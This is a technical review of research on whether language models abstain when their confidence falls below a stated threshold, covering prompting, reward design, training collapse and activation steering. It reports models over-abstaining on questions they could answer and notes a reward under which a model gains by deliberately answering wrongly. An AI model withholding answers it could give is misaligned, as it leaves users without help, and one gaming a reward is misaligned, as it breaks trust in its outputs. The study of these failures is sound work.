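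The wording with no threshold produced more abstention than five of the six wordings that had one. The "I abstain" line both names a reply and restricts the format, and the experiment can't fully separate these effects. Restricting the format probably isn't enough by itself to produce high abstention, because asking for a short reply lowered it. Naming a reply isn't enough either, since the two point-based wordings name "I don't know" and led to only 24% and 35% abstention.

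Neither penalties nor credits were consistently more effective. At the same threshold, the penalty wording led to more abstention than one credit wording and less than another. Raising the threshold, which is also the credit for abstaining, hardly affected Moon's models, whereas a larger credit strongly affected GPT-5-mini in Zong and colleagues' tests. Moon suggests that both results could be right if it matters more whether abstaining earns credit than how much it earns. However, Zong and colleagues raised the credit far more than Moon did.

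### A question answered at 0.9 but declined at 0.5

Suppose a model is asked who directed an obscure film, and it abstains at a threshold of 0.5 but answers at 0.9. Abstaining at 0.5 follows the rule only if the model's probability of being right is at most 50%, and answering at 0.9 follows it only if that probability is above 90%, so no single probability fits both decisions. The opposite pattern, answering at 0.5 and abstaining at 0.9, is consistent with any probability above 50% and up to 90%.

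Moon's monotonicity test counts the questions on which a model abstains at one threshold but answers at a higher one. It can be run without knowing the right answers or measuring the model's confidence. Across five thresholds from 0.5 to 0.99, without the "I abstain" line, the share of such questions was 30%, 37% and 40% for the three OLMo 3 checkpoints and between 1.4% and 8.6% for the other nine. The average over all 12 was 13.5%.

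Some of these reversals could be noise. Moon had the models always write their most probable token, so chance played no part in any single reply, but a model that is nearly undecided can still switch when a digit in the prompt changes. OLMo 3 seems to have often been nearly undecided. When Moon ran the released model five times on each of 100 questions with some randomness, it made the same decision all five times on only 45 of them, compared with 79 for Tulu 3. The 40% is therefore the share of questions with inconsistent decisions, and may overstate how often the threshold itself caused a reversal.

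Passing the test doesn't prove compliance, since a model that abstains on everything never reverses a decision. With the "I abstain" line, only 2% of decisions on average failed the test, but the models abstained on nearly everything. They could have been complying if they assigned almost every answer a less than even chance of being right. For OLMo 3, those estimates would have been reasonable on average, because it declined 483 of the 500 questions and, when forced to answer them, was right only 32% of the time.

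But many of the answers behind that average were more likely right than wrong. After Moon recalibrated each model's P(True), an average of 46% of the forced answers across the checkpoints had an estimated chance of more than 50% of being right, and 71% of those were right. A model with good estimates would have answered many of the questions that these models declined.

### Supplying the probability

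A model might understand the threshold but have no usable estimate of its chance of being correct. To test this, Moon supplied the estimate. The prompt contained a question, the model's own forced answer, a stated probability that the answer was correct, and then the scoring rule. The model chose between two letters, one for giving the answer and one for abstaining. Moon recorded the probability of the "give" letter and averaged it over both orders of the options. The test used 50 questions, seven stated probabilities from 20% to 95%, and thresholds of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9.

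If the stated probability is 70%, the model should answer at a threshold of 0.5 and abstain at 0.9. At 20% it should abstain at both thresholds, and at 95% it should answer at both. Moon's responsiveness measure starts with how much the probability of answering drops between thresholds 0.5 and 0.9 when the stated probability is 60%, 70%, 80% or 85%. It then subtracts the average drop at 20%, 40% and 95%, where the threshold should make no difference. This corrects for any general reluctance to answer caused by a larger number in the rule. A model that follows the rule perfectly scores 1, and one that ignores the threshold scores 0.

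The 12 checkpoints averaged 0.037. This is very low, although the scale gives low scores to any model that responds gradually. For example, suppose a model has the right thresholds but answers only 80% of the time when the stated probability is 80% and the threshold is 0.5. If it responds equally gradually at a threshold of 0.9, it scores 0.22.

Moon estimated each model's effective threshold, the stated probability at which it was equally likely to answer or abstain. For the released OLMo 3, this was 0.55, 0.64 and 0.68 at stated thresholds of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9, so it rose by only 13 percentage points when the stated threshold rose by 40. Tulu 3's effective threshold fell as the stated threshold rose, and OLMo 2 barely responded to the stated probability.

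OLMo 3's decisions depended almost entirely on the stated probability, but Tulu 3's and SmolLM3's depended about as much on the model's own P(True) for the answer. For those two, a low score could partly reflect a difference between the two probabilities. Their scores also rose when Moon removed the question and answer, leaving only the numbers. The Tulu 3 checkpoints rose from 0.03–0.05 to 0.30–0.51, and the average for all 12 was 0.18. Wu and colleagues likewise found that models handled a gamble better when it was the whole task.

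Two exploratory models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, did much better on the original probe, scoring 0.46 and 0.31, although Moon tested them on only 20 questions. But when they answered questions themselves with the "I abstain" line, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 increased their abstention by only 3.4 and 2.6 points. The probe's prompt includes both numbers, so the model only has to compare them. When answering for itself, the model must first estimate its chance of being right, which the prompt doesn't ask for as a separate step.

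The two models had information that could have supported such an estimate. Their P(True) scores separated right answers from wrong ones with a ranking quality of 0.88 and 0.85. But the models produced these scores in a separate chat, after the answer was complete, whereas an "I abstain" decision comes in the first few words of a reply. The models may not have had the information at that point, or may not have used it. Moon's tests don't distinguish between these explanations.

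### Which replies count as abstentions

These abstention rates depend on how the researcher classifies replies. Moon's main grader was a language model, Qwen3-30B, which classified each reply as an attempt to answer or an abstention. A simpler grader searched the first sentence for phrases such as "I do not know" or "abstain". The main grader counts a reply that discusses a film at length without naming its director as an abstention, but the simpler grader does not.

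Such replies were common. At a threshold of 0.75 without the "I abstain" line, both graders counted 12.7% of replies as abstentions, and the main grader alone counted another 7.7%. Nearly all the abstentions that the main grader found in OLMo 2, Tulu 3 and SmolLM3 were ones that only it counted. Some were merely unfinished, including about a quarter of the released OLMo 3's undeclared abstentions, which had reached the length limit.

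Moon and a second rater, the AI model Claude, labelled 300 replies without knowing which grader had given which label. On a random sample of 240, the main grader matched their final labels 97.1% of the time, and the phrase rule matched them 83.8% of the time. This favours the main grader, but language models can make systematic errors too. In *AgentAbstain* (2026), a test of AI agents that should sometimes decline to act, a language-model judge disagreed with the majority of three people on 4 of 200 replies, and in all four it counted an abstention where the majority did not.

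Some of Moon's conclusions hold when the grader changes. All 12 checkpoints still scored below the always-abstain baseline under the phrase rule. The effect of the "I abstain" line also remains, because the two graders disagreed on only 0.4% of replies that followed it.

The monotonicity results vary more across recipes. Under the phrase rule, the share of questions with reversed decisions rose to between 32% and 54% for the OLMo 3 checkpoints but fell to 2.3% or less for the other three recipes. The evidence of inconsistent decisions is therefore solid for OLMo 3 but weak for the others.

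The choice of grader matters most for the third requirement, whether a model abstains on the right questions. Moon compared each model's abstentions with those of a policy that abstains equally often, but on the questions with the lowest P(True). Under the main grader, the models on average withheld 6.8 more correct answers per 100 abstentions than this policy did, with individual checkpoints ranging from 29 fewer to 19 more.

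The phrase rule found so few abstentions that the comparison was possible for only four checkpoints. On those four, the average was 9.7 under the main grader and 29.6 under the phrase rule. A model may also give one answer when forced and another when free to abstain, which complicates the comparison. Two checks for this changed the 12-checkpoint average from 6.8 to 1.3 in one case and to 14.8 in the other.

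Moon also asked the models for a confidence figure in a follow-up message. Under the main grader, the models answered 6.2 points more often when this figure was above the threshold than when it was below. Under the phrase rule, they answered 3.2 points less often. Moon treats both comparisons as evidence about how difficult the measurement is and draws no firm conclusion about how the models decide.

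### Whether the threshold changes the model's confidence

The monotonicity test assumes that a model's probability of being right doesn't depend on the threshold in the prompt, but Moon's experiment can't rule out that it does. A strict threshold might lead a model to consider the question more carefully or settle on a different answer. Its decisions could then be consistent with its confidence at each threshold.

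For the film question, changing one number in the prompt would have to raise that confidence from at most 50% to above 90%. Smaller shifts could explain reversals between closer thresholds, such as 0.95 and 0.99, and Moon's totals combine reversals of every size.

Evidence from other models counts against large shifts in confidence. In Wang and colleagues' tests, stated confidence hardly changed with the penalty. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), Kumaran, Daw and colleagues measured GPT-4o's confidence before introducing any threshold. That measurement helped predict its abstentions at each later threshold, which suggests that the threshold mainly affected the decision rather than the model's confidence. In Moon's probe, OLMo 3 responded weakly to the threshold even though it relied almost entirely on the probability in the prompt, so a shift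 in its own confidence probably doesn't explain the weak response.

### Small models and frontier models

Moon tested no frontier models, and the four that Kalai and colleagues tested did generally abstain more as the threshold rose. To compare more closely, Moon gave the four released small models 200 questions from SimpleQA Verified, a revised version of the test that Kalai and colleagues used. The small models also scored below zero at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, but unlike the frontier models, none abstained detectably more at 0.9 than at 0.75.

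Model size may explain part of the difference. In three model families, the larger model responded more to the threshold in the probe. The score rose from 0.01 to 0.25 between the 7B and 32B versions of OLMo 2, and from 0.15 to 0.46 between Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B. But these larger models hardly changed how often they abstained on their own answers. Moon varied the threshold only in Kalai and colleagues' wording, with and without the "I abstain" line, so another wording might have produced a stronger response.

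Kumaran and colleagues used a more explicit prompt, instructing the model to choose an answer, silently rate its chance of being right from 0 to 100, and compare that number with the threshold. GPT-4o abstained more as the threshold rose from 0 to 100%, but it was far too cautious. When its measured confidence was 80%, it was equally likely to answer or abstain at a threshold of only 46%. Moon points out that it abstained on 47% of the questions at a threshold of 10%. It should have answered all of them, because even a random guess among the four options has a 25% chance of being right.

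The same prompt had almost no effect on Gemma 3 27B, which abstained on fewer than 5% of questions at thresholds below 80%. The researchers generated 20 paraphrases, and with 13 of them the model abstained on more than 80% of questions at a threshold of 100%. For their main experiment, they used the paraphrase that produced the most abstention at that threshold. If they had tested only the original prompt, Gemma would have appeared unable to respond to a threshold.

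## Experiments that train a threshold or apply it from outside

If a company wants its assistant to treat an error as nine times as bad as a right answer is good, the assistant needs a confidence threshold of 0.9. Writing that number into the prompt may hardly change the assistant's behavior. The company can instead build the penalty into the training reward, which gives the model one fixed threshold. It can also train a model on many penalties and state in the prompt which one applies, or use separate software to decide whether to answer by comparing a confidence score with a cut-off. Researchers have tried all three, mostly on small open models and on questions with short, checkable answers.

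### Rewards for abstaining and for honest confidence

Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, give a model 1 point for a right answer, −*L* for a wrong one and 0 for "I don't know". A reward-maximizing model then answers when its probability *p* of being right is above *L*/(1 + *L*). Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, choose a threshold *t* and set the penalty at *t*/(1 − *t*), which is the same reward written in terms of the threshold. Terven and colleagues multiply these rewards by 1 − *t*, so a right answer earns 1 − *t*, a wrong one −*t* and an abstention 0. The expected reward for answering is then *p* − *t*. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) lets a model abstain partway through its reasoning for a fixed reward, and the size of that reward controls how often it abstains.

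The scale makes no difference at a single threshold, but it matters when training mixes several. Under Terven and colleagues' scores, a model that ignores the threshold in its prompt does best by applying the average threshold. Under the other two rewards, it does best by applying the average penalty, which depends mostly on the strictest thresholds. Wu, Liu and colleagues draw *t* evenly between 0 and 1. The average of *t*/(1 − *t*) over that range is infinite, so a model that ignored *t* would do best by answering only when certain.

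Under another kind of reward, the model must answer every question during training and state a confidence *c*. It earns 2*c* − *c*² if the answer is right and −*c*² if it is wrong. Apart from its scale and a constant, this reward is the earlier score averaged over all thresholds, so the model again does best by stating the true probability *p* that its answer is right. Its expected reward is then *p*², so it also gains from being right more often. After training, software can apply any threshold to *c*.

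The credit for correctness is essential because without it a model can earn more by deliberately answering wrongly. In *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) consider a reward of 1 minus the Brier score alone. A model that is right 40% of the time and reports 40% confidence earns 0.76 on average, but it would earn 1 if it deliberately answered wrongly and reported 0%. Adding one point for each right answer raises the first average to 1.16 and leaves the second at 1. Che and colleagues recommend adding more than one point.

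### One model for each penalty

Mohamadi and colleagues trained a separate specialist copy of Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, for each error penalty *L* of 0, 1, 2, 5 and 10. They trained on 3,994 of the harder problems in MATH, a collection of competition problems, and tested on 2,538 others. For comparison, they trained another copy to state its confidence, using a reward for correctness plus a Brier-type score, and had software apply the threshold *L*/(1 + *L*). The table gives percentages of all problems, except in the last column, which gives the specialist's lead in points per 100 problems.

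| Penalty | Specialist: right | Wrong | Abstained | Confidence plus threshold: right | Wrong | Abstained | Specialist's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.5 | 11.4 | 0.1 | 88.7 | 11.3 | 0.0 | −0.3 |
| 1 | 87.6 | 6.3 | 6.1 | 87.3 | 7.4 | 5.3 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 85.8 | 6.1 | 8.2 | 80.9 | 5.8 | 13.2 | 4.4 |
| 5 | 81.8 | 5.2 | 13.0 | 80.9 | 5.8 | 13.3 | 4.0 |
| 10 | 62.9 | 2.8 | 34.4 | 42.7 | 2.6 | 54.7 | 18.6 |

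Training with a penalty of 1 nearly halved the errors and lost less than one right answer per 100 problems. Training with a penalty of 10 lost about three right answers for each error avoided, which is still worthwhile when an error loses 10 points. The penalty-1 specialist also tended to abstain where an answer was likely to be wrong. On the problems where it usually abstained, the model trained without a penalty was right only 34% of the time, compared with 88% overall.

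The rival method's results at penalties of 2 and 5 are almost identical, so it must rarely have stated a confidence between 67% and 83%. Mohamadi and colleagues applied the theoretical cut-offs to the stated confidence without recalibrating it, and recalibration might have narrowed the gap. They also chose which training checkpoint to report by its score on the test problems, which may inflate both methods' results.

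A medical experiment compares training with prompting more directly. Before any penalty training, Qwen3-1.7B abstained on 6.6% of medical exam questions when the prompt stated a penalty of 1 for wrong answers, and on 5.9% when it stated a penalty of 5. Versions trained separately at penalties of 1, 2 and 5 answered only 54%, 21% and 7% of the questions, and accuracy on the questions they answered rose to 59%, 76% and 87%. The pattern held on a second exam with much longer questions, where they answered 76%, 26% and 6%.

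Strictly, a new penalty requires a new specialist, but in practice one trained at a nearby penalty may be good enough. Under a penalty of 2, the MATH model trained at a penalty of 1 scored 0.753 per problem and the one trained at 2 scored 0.749. A company with a penalty of 3 could probably use an existing specialist, but the differences between specialists are larger at high penalties. Under a penalty of 10, the model trained at 5 scored 0.282 and the one trained at 10 scored 0.392.

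### One model that reads the penalty from its prompt

A single model that followed any stated penalty would be more convenient than a specialist for each one. Mohamadi and colleagues trained such a model on MATH, drawing the penalty at random from the same five values and stating it in the prompt. Its abstention rate rose by only 8 percentage points from the lowest penalty to the highest, compared with 34 points across the specialists. A model trained at a fixed penalty of 3.6, the average of the five, did slightly better. The flexible model had apparently learned to do little more than apply the average penalty.

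Wu, Liu and colleagues were even less successful. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on math problems with a random threshold in each prompt and tested it on AIME 2024, a competition for strong high-school students. Abstention and error rates hardly changed with the threshold. The model also abstained too often at a threshold of 0, where it should always have answered. This over-abstention is consistent with the infinite average penalty, although the experiment doesn't isolate the cause.

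Terven and colleagues tested whether such training carries over to new thresholds. They trained Qwen3-14B on 504 TriviaQA questions at thresholds of 0.60, 0.75 and 0.90, then tested it on 2,000 others at 0.65 and 0.85. Training made the model far more cautious. With the threshold in the prompt, the original model answered 79% of the test questions, while the version trained on every question at all three thresholds answered 28%. But the share that this version answered fell by only 2.0 percentage points when the threshold rose from 0.65 to 0.85. It fell by 2.2 points in a control where the prompts stated different thresholds but the reward always used 0.75. Matching the reward to the stated threshold therefore did not measurably increase how much the model adjusted to it.

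The way these methods process rewards may explain part of the failure. They sample several replies to each prompt and reinforce those with rewards above the average of the others. Suppose all eight replies are answers and three are right. Raising the threshold lowers all eight rewards by the same amount, so each right reply's reward is still 5/7 above the average of the other seven. The threshold has an effect only if some replies are abstentions. Terven and colleagues describe this as a difficulty with the reward and don't claim that it caused their results.

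A popular method called GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in the group, and Che and colleagues show that this can remove the effect of the penalty's size. If a group contains seven abstentions and one answer, the answer's adjusted reward is +√7 when it is right and −√7 when it is wrong, whether an error loses 1 point or 9. A model that rarely answers is then effectively trained with a penalty of 1, which gives a threshold of 0.5. The same happens in any group with only two of the three outcomes, because the adjusted rewards then depend only on how many replies have each outcome. Terven and colleagues turned this rescaling off, and Mohamadi and colleagues used a variant without it. Wu, Liu and colleagues used GRPO in their failed experiment, so the rescaling may have contributed to the failure.

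Moon trained OLMo 3 7B to imitate correct decisions, without using rewards. The prompts paired 2,276 training questions with thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9. The target reply was the model's own answer if its recalibrated P(True) was above the threshold, and "I don't know" otherwise. The table shows coverage on new questions for this model and for a later version trained at four thresholds.

| Stated threshold | Trained at 0.5 and 0.9 | Trained at 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 |
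|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 17% | 64% |
| 0.5 | 31% | 27% |
| 0.75 | 1% | 5% |

The model answered 17% of questions at a threshold of 0.3 and 31% at 0.5, although it should answer fewer as the threshold rises. One likely reason is that it was trained at only two thresholds, a moderate one and 0.9, where the target was to abstain on 97% of the training questions. Training at four thresholds removed the reversal and gave positive scores at 0.4 and 0.6, which were not used in training. The new version still failed the test that Moon had set in advance, because its decisions at a new threshold matched the correct rule for that threshold no better than the rule for a neighboring one. It also had 50% more training examples and was trained only once, so the extra thresholds may not account for all of the improvement.

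Both versions failed when the wording changed. Adding "Keep your reply to a few words" before the question raised the first version's coverage at a threshold of 0.75 from 1% to at least 93%, and the second version's coverage was also 93%. Moon tried the same recipe once on Qwen2.5-7B, and the model scored 0.088 points per question at the unseen threshold of 0.75, up from −0.054 before training. So the failure on OLMo 3 doesn't show that the approach can't work.

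### Training that ends in constant abstention

Penalties can also train a model to abstain on questions it can answer. If a model answers a question with probability *a*, its training signal is proportional to *a*(1 − *a*). When *a* is close to zero, the model almost never gives an answer that training can score. Developers usually add a KL penalty, which pulls the model back toward its original behavior. Che and colleagues prove that this pull on the decision to answer shrinks by the same factor, so it nearly disappears when the model has almost stopped answering and correction is most needed.

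The proof requires that answering every question would lose points on average and that the model's willingness to answer is partly shared across questions. Losses on hard questions then make the model less willing to answer easy ones too. Meanwhile, the average reward rises from a negative value toward zero, which looks like progress on a training chart.

Che and colleagues reproduced this on Qwen2.5-1.5B with a mix of easy and hard trivia questions. On 500 easy questions that the model had not trained on, the median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to below 0.01 within ten training steps and stayed near zero for 8,000 steps. When forced to answer, the model was still right 94% to 97% of the time. In a control run, the researchers removed only the reward signal from the hard questions, and the median stayed at 1.000. The results were the same in all three pairs of runs. In a single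 run on a 7B model, answering also collapsed within ten steps, then recovered after more than 6,000.

The collapse into near-total abstention is hard to distinguish from a sensible response to a severe penalty. Mohamadi and colleagues saw such abstention twice. On logic puzzles, the model trained at a penalty of 20 abstained on everything and scored zero, although the model trained at 10 would have earned 0.56 points per puzzle under the same penalty. On the medical questions, the model trained at 10 abstained on 99.6%. Abstaining was the better choice in that case, because the model trained at 5 would have scored about −0.03 under a penalty of 10.

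Stopping training early can mislead in the other direction. The puzzle model trained at 10 abstained on 97% of easy puzzles around step 80, but on only 10% by step 300. Forcing the model to answer is the most direct check, because it shows whether the model could have answered the questions it declines.

### Software that applies the threshold

A model trained to state its confidence has no option to abstain during training, so it can't collapse in this way. Che and colleagues trained their 1.5B model on the same questions with a point-based reward for correctness plus a Brier-type score. Coverage under an external threshold rose from 47% to about 80%, and accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. They used a small added component to read confidence from the model's internal state, so the result may not apply to confidence that a model expresses in words.

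After abandoning random thresholds, Wu, Liu and colleagues trained models to state their confidence. On BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard math problems, Qwen3-4B-Instruct's confidence had a ranking quality of 0.90 and its accuracy was 40%, compared with 0.79 and 36% after ordinary training for correctness. At a threshold of 0.5, software using the new confidence scores would have answered correctly or withheld a wrong answer on 78% of the problems, twice the 39% after ordinary training. GPT-5 got 68% of the problems right, but its stated confidence had a ranking quality of only 0.71. The comparison favors the smaller model because it was trained for this task, whereas GPT-5 was only asked to give a confidence figure.

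This training uses no threshold, so thresholds applied afterward can't be divided into seen and unseen. When the researchers varied the cut-off, accuracy on the answered questions stayed close to or above the cut-off across nearly the whole range. They also tested the critic, a second network that predicts the reward during training. Its ranking quality was 0.88, and its calibration error was 6 points, compared with 18 points for the stated confidence.

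Moving to a different subject hurt performance more. On SimpleQA's factual questions, the math-trained model's ranking quality was 0.70, up from 0.56 before training, but it was right only 6% of the time and its calibration error was 46 points. At a threshold of 0.5, it chose correctly between answering and abstaining on 54% of the questions, while always abstaining would have been correct on 94%. The model's ability to rank answers partly transferred, but its confidence was far too high to use without recalibration.

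Training a model to state its confidence can also fail on familiar questions. Moon trained OLMo 3 by imitation to state its recalibrated P(True), but in two of three runs the model stated 29% confidence for at least 98.9% of its answers.

Terven and colleagues left the answering model unchanged and trained a second copy of it as a selector, which judges whether a proposed answer is correct. They trained the selector on 8,000 marked answers to 2,000 questions and calibrated it on another 500 questions. A simpler filter used the original model's P(True), calibrated on the same 500 questions. The table gives coverage on 200 TriviaQA questions and includes the reward-trained model from the previous experiment for comparison.

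| System | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, threshold in prompt | 78.0% | 78.5% | 78.0% | 77.0% | 75.5% | 75.0% |
| Reward-trained model, threshold in prompt | 29.8% | 30.8% | 30.3% | 28.8% | 26.5% | 24.5% |
| Calibrated P(True) filter | 46.5% | 41.0% | 23.5% | 0.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Trained selector | 45.7% | 42.3% | 33.5% | 18.8% | 10.3% | 1.3% |

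The reward-trained model scored below zero at every threshold from 0.75 up, while the selector stayed above zero at all six. At 0.90, 24% of the reward-trained model's answers were wrong, against 2% of the selector's. On the full 2,000 test questions at thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85, the selector averaged 31% coverage against the filter's 20%, and 14.5% of its answers were wrong against 23% of the filter's. The selector had more labelled examples than the reward-trained model, so these results compare working systems but don't isolate the effect of the training method.

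The selector's advantage weakened on NQ-Open, a collection of questions that people typed into Google. With its TriviaQA calibration, it scored an average of −0.012, better than the filter's −0.031 but worse than always abstaining. Some of that loss comes from strict marking, because the researchers accepted only answers that exactly matched a list. In a check of 150 replies, 40 that had been marked wrong were right. Correcting them raised the score to −0.004, which is indistinguishable from zero.

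Moon also tested an external threshold on the 12 small checkpoints from the previous section. The software gave the model's forced answer whenever the model's recalibrated P(True) exceeded the threshold. The baseline is the "I abstain" line, which had made the models abstain so often. Scores are points per question above the score for always abstaining, and each abstention earns credit *t*.

| Threshold | Coverage, software | Coverage, "I abstain" line | Answered accuracy, software | Score, software | Score, "I abstain" line | Score, perfect selection |
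|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 46% | 7% | 71% | 0.092 | 0.025 | 0.237 |
| 0.75 | 17% | 9% | 82% | 0.012 | 0.008 | 0.119 |
| 0.9 | 4% | 8% | 89% | 0.001 | −0.005 | 0.047 |

The software guarantees that coverage falls as the threshold rises, but it doesn't guarantee a good score. The software was clearly better at a threshold of 0.5, but at 0.75 the difference could be due to chance, and at 0.9 it scored almost no higher than never answering. Giving only the correct answers would have scored far higher at every threshold, so the weak confidence score limits the result.

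These figures also depend on recalibrating with labelled questions from the same test. When Moon calibrated on TriviaQA and applied the threshold to PopQA's more obscure questions, the software answered 29% of them at 0.75 and scored below always abstaining. It also scored 0.071 points per question worse than the "I abstain" line. Calibrating on PopQA and testing on TriviaQA made the software too cautious, but it still beat the line by 0.104 points at 0.5. A company is therefore most at risk when its users ask harder questions than those in its calibration set.

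### Choosing a method for a deployed assistant

For a company that has one known penalty, can train the model and can check answers automatically, the MATH results favor a specialist, especially when the penalty is high. The company should watch coverage and forced answers during training, since the average reward can rise while the assistant stops answering. It will also lose some right answers, and sending abstentions to a specialist trained with a lower penalty is a poor way to recover them. In Mohamadi and colleagues' tests, passing the penalty-10 model's abstentions to the penalty-5 model raised right answers from 63% to 83%, but errors rose from 2.8% to 5.4%. Under a penalty of 10, the average score per problem falls from 0.35 to 0.29.

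If penalties differ between customers, an external threshold is the safer choice, because changing it requires no retraining. It also works for a company that only rents access to a model, if the interface supplies a usable confidence score. Filters based on P(True) and trained selectors need an extra query for every answer. A model that states its confidence in the reply doesn't need that query, but the stated confidence may take only a few distinct values, as it seems to have done on MATH.

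A few hundred labelled questions can be enough to set an external threshold. On OLMo 3 at a threshold of 0.75, Moon's external threshold lost 0.042 points per question with 100 labels, gained 0.023 with 200 and gained 0.036 with 2,540. Without recalibration, it lost 0.887. The labelled questions must resemble the ones users ask. Strict penalties require more labelled questions, because few answers score high enough to test a high cut-off.

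In these experiments, which cover models of up to 14 billion parameters, a model trained to read the penalty from its prompt is not yet a dependable substitute for a threshold applied from outside. Asking for a short reply, as users routinely do, was enough on its own to undo OLMo 3's trained abstention. Before relying on such a model, a company should test it with penalties it wasn't trained on and with ordinary changes of wording, and compare its score with that of an assistant that never answers.

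## Measurements inside the model: does confidence drive abstention?

An external threshold is easy to inspect because the score and the cut-off are both outside the model. When a model decides for itself whether to answer, there is no external score or cut-off to inspect. Its abstentions may depend on an internal estimate of its chance of being right, but they may also depend on the topic, the phrasing of the question or a tendency learned in training. Auditing this internal estimate is worthwhile only if it exists and affects the model's decisions.

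Kumaran and colleagues used four phases to test whether confidence drives abstention. They measured the models' confidence, let the models abstain, altered one model's internal state, and finally stated thresholds in the prompt. The models were GPT-4o (now an old model), Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B. The questions came from SimpleQA and were converted to multiple choice.

### Confidence measured before abstaining was possible

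In Phase 1 the models had to choose one of four options on each of 1,000 questions. One question was who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010, and the options were Michael Sugeno (the right answer), Kazuo Tanaka, Linus Pauling and "Golden Gate". The models answered with an option's number, and the researchers used the token probability of that number as a measure of confidence. These probabilities were too high, so the researchers scaled them down using 1,000 other questions. In a separate query, they showed the model its answer and asked it to rate its confidence on a ten-step verbal scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain".

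Phase 2 repeated the questions with abstaining as a fifth option. GPT-4o's share of right answers fell from 63.7% in Phase 1 to 30.0%. It got 13.4% wrong and abstained on the other 56.6%. Per 100 questions, the option to abstain removed about 34 right answers and 23 wrong ones. With one point for a right answer and none for abstaining, this raises the score only if an error loses more than about 1.5 points.

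Kumaran and colleagues then fitted a curve in which the chance of abstaining falls smoothly as Phase 1 confidence rises. GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain at a confidence of about 77%. The shift is gradual, since the curve implies that the model would abstain on about 73% of questions at 57% confidence and 27% at 97%. The location of the threshold is also uncertain, because the published coefficients put it at 77% when the fit includes other factors but at 56% when it uses confidence alone.

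The other factors were the question's difficulty, how closely Wikipedia text matched it, and its topic and wording. Confidence predicted abstention about ten times as strongly as any of them, but most of the variation remained unexplained. On a scale where 0 means predicting no better than the average abstention rate would and 1 means predicting perfectly, confidence alone scored 0.11 and all the factors together scored 0.14.

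| Model | Right when forced to answer | Abstained when allowed to | Confidence at which both choices were equally likely | Ranking quality, token probability | Ranking quality, verbal confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 64% | 57% | 77% | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55% | 27% | 38% | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| DeepSeek 671B | 68% | 82% | 74% | 0.68 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 80B | 66% | 44% | 68% | 0.70 | 0.60 |

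All four models abstained more when they were less confident. The researchers left out a fifth model, Llama 3.1 70B, because it abstained on only 4% of the questions.

The cut-offs in the table depend on the prompt as well as the models. The prompt included a warning that some questions might have no correct option, although all of them did, and the sentence "It's better to be safe than sorry." A milder prompt would probably have lowered the cut-offs. But every question came with the same warning, so the warning can't explain why a model declined one question and answered another.

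The multiple-choice format is a more serious problem because it can produce a threshold without any self-assessment. Suppose a model always gives the fifth option a third of its probability and divides the rest among the other four in the same proportions as before. An option that had 70% in Phase 1 now has 47%, which beats the fifth option's 33%, so the model answers. An option that had 40% now has 27%, so the model abstains. This model has a threshold of 50% even though the probability it gives to abstaining never changes.

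Kumaran and colleagues checked for this. Between the phases, the relative probabilities of the four real options changed more on questions where the models abstained. The researchers interpret this as reassessment, but the evidence is weak because any change of prompt can easily reorder options whose probabilities start out close. A better reply is that verbal confidence, which came from a separate query, also helped predict abstention.

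### Steering the internal state

To test whether confidence causes abstention, the researchers tried to change the model's confidence directly, using activation steering. A language model processes a prompt in a series of layers, and after each layer its internal state is a long list of numbers. In activation steering, researchers look for a direction, a pattern of increases and decreases in those numbers that accompanies some property. They then add that direction to the state while the model runs.

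Kumaran and colleagues did this with Gemma, whose internal state is open to researchers. They chose 50 questions that Gemma answered correctly. On 25 of them it strongly preferred its answer to abstaining, and on the other 25 it preferred its answer only weakly or not at all. They subtracted the average state on the weak-preference questions from the average on the strong-preference ones to get the direction. Adding this direction to the state should raise confidence, and subtracting it should lower confidence. Each change was between 1.5% and 6% of the state's usual size.

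On 500 new questions, Gemma abstained about 29% of the time without steering. Averaged over 11 middle layers, the strongest steering toward low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and the strongest steering toward high confidence reduced it to 7.0%. From the first of these settings to the second, Gemma's accuracy on the questions it answered fell from 59.2% to 53.7%. The extra answers were therefore right about 51% of the time, not much less often than the answers Gemma gave when it abstained most.

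Steering might change how confident the model is, or how much confidence it requires before answering. The researchers used a mediation analysis to estimate how much of the effect passed through each route, multiplying steering's effect on an intermediate quantity by that quantity's effect on abstention. One unit of steering shifted probability from abstaining to the best answer by 0.107, and a full unit of that shift would lower the log-odds of abstaining by 5.15. The product is −0.55, which is 67% of the total effect of −0.82. By the same method, a changed decision rule accounts for −0.22, or 26%. A direct effect of −0.32 also remained, so the three parts sum to −1.09, which is larger than the total effect. The percentages are only a rough guide because effects on log-odds don't add up exactly.

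The researchers' measure of the confidence shift weakens the 67% figure as evidence. They subtracted the gain in the abstention option's probability from the gain in the best answer's probability. Gemma always picks the most probable option, so it abstains exactly when the abstention option is more probable than the best answer. A change in the gap between these probabilities is therefore almost the same as a change in the decision. In their supplement, the researchers make a similar point about Phase 4, where confidence measured with the abstention option present already reflected the decision.

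The steering direction has the same weakness. It comes from prompts that offered abstention, and from questions sorted by how strongly Gemma leaned toward answering over abstaining. It could push the model toward or away from option 5, the abstention option, without changing any estimate of whether its answer is right. Kumaran and colleagues chose these prompts because they thought a direction should come from the setting where it will be used.

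### Stated thresholds

Phase 4 was the test of stated thresholds. GPT-4o was far too cautious in it, abstaining on 47% of the questions at a threshold of 10%. Gemma responded only after the researchers had searched through 20 paraphrases of the prompt.

The prompt may have contributed to GPT-4o's caution. It described option 5 as asking for advice from an "oracle", a model that knows all the correct answers. Free access to a perfect source would make deferring the better choice at almost any level of confidence, so the prompt gave GPT-4o a reason to abstain even when the threshold was low.

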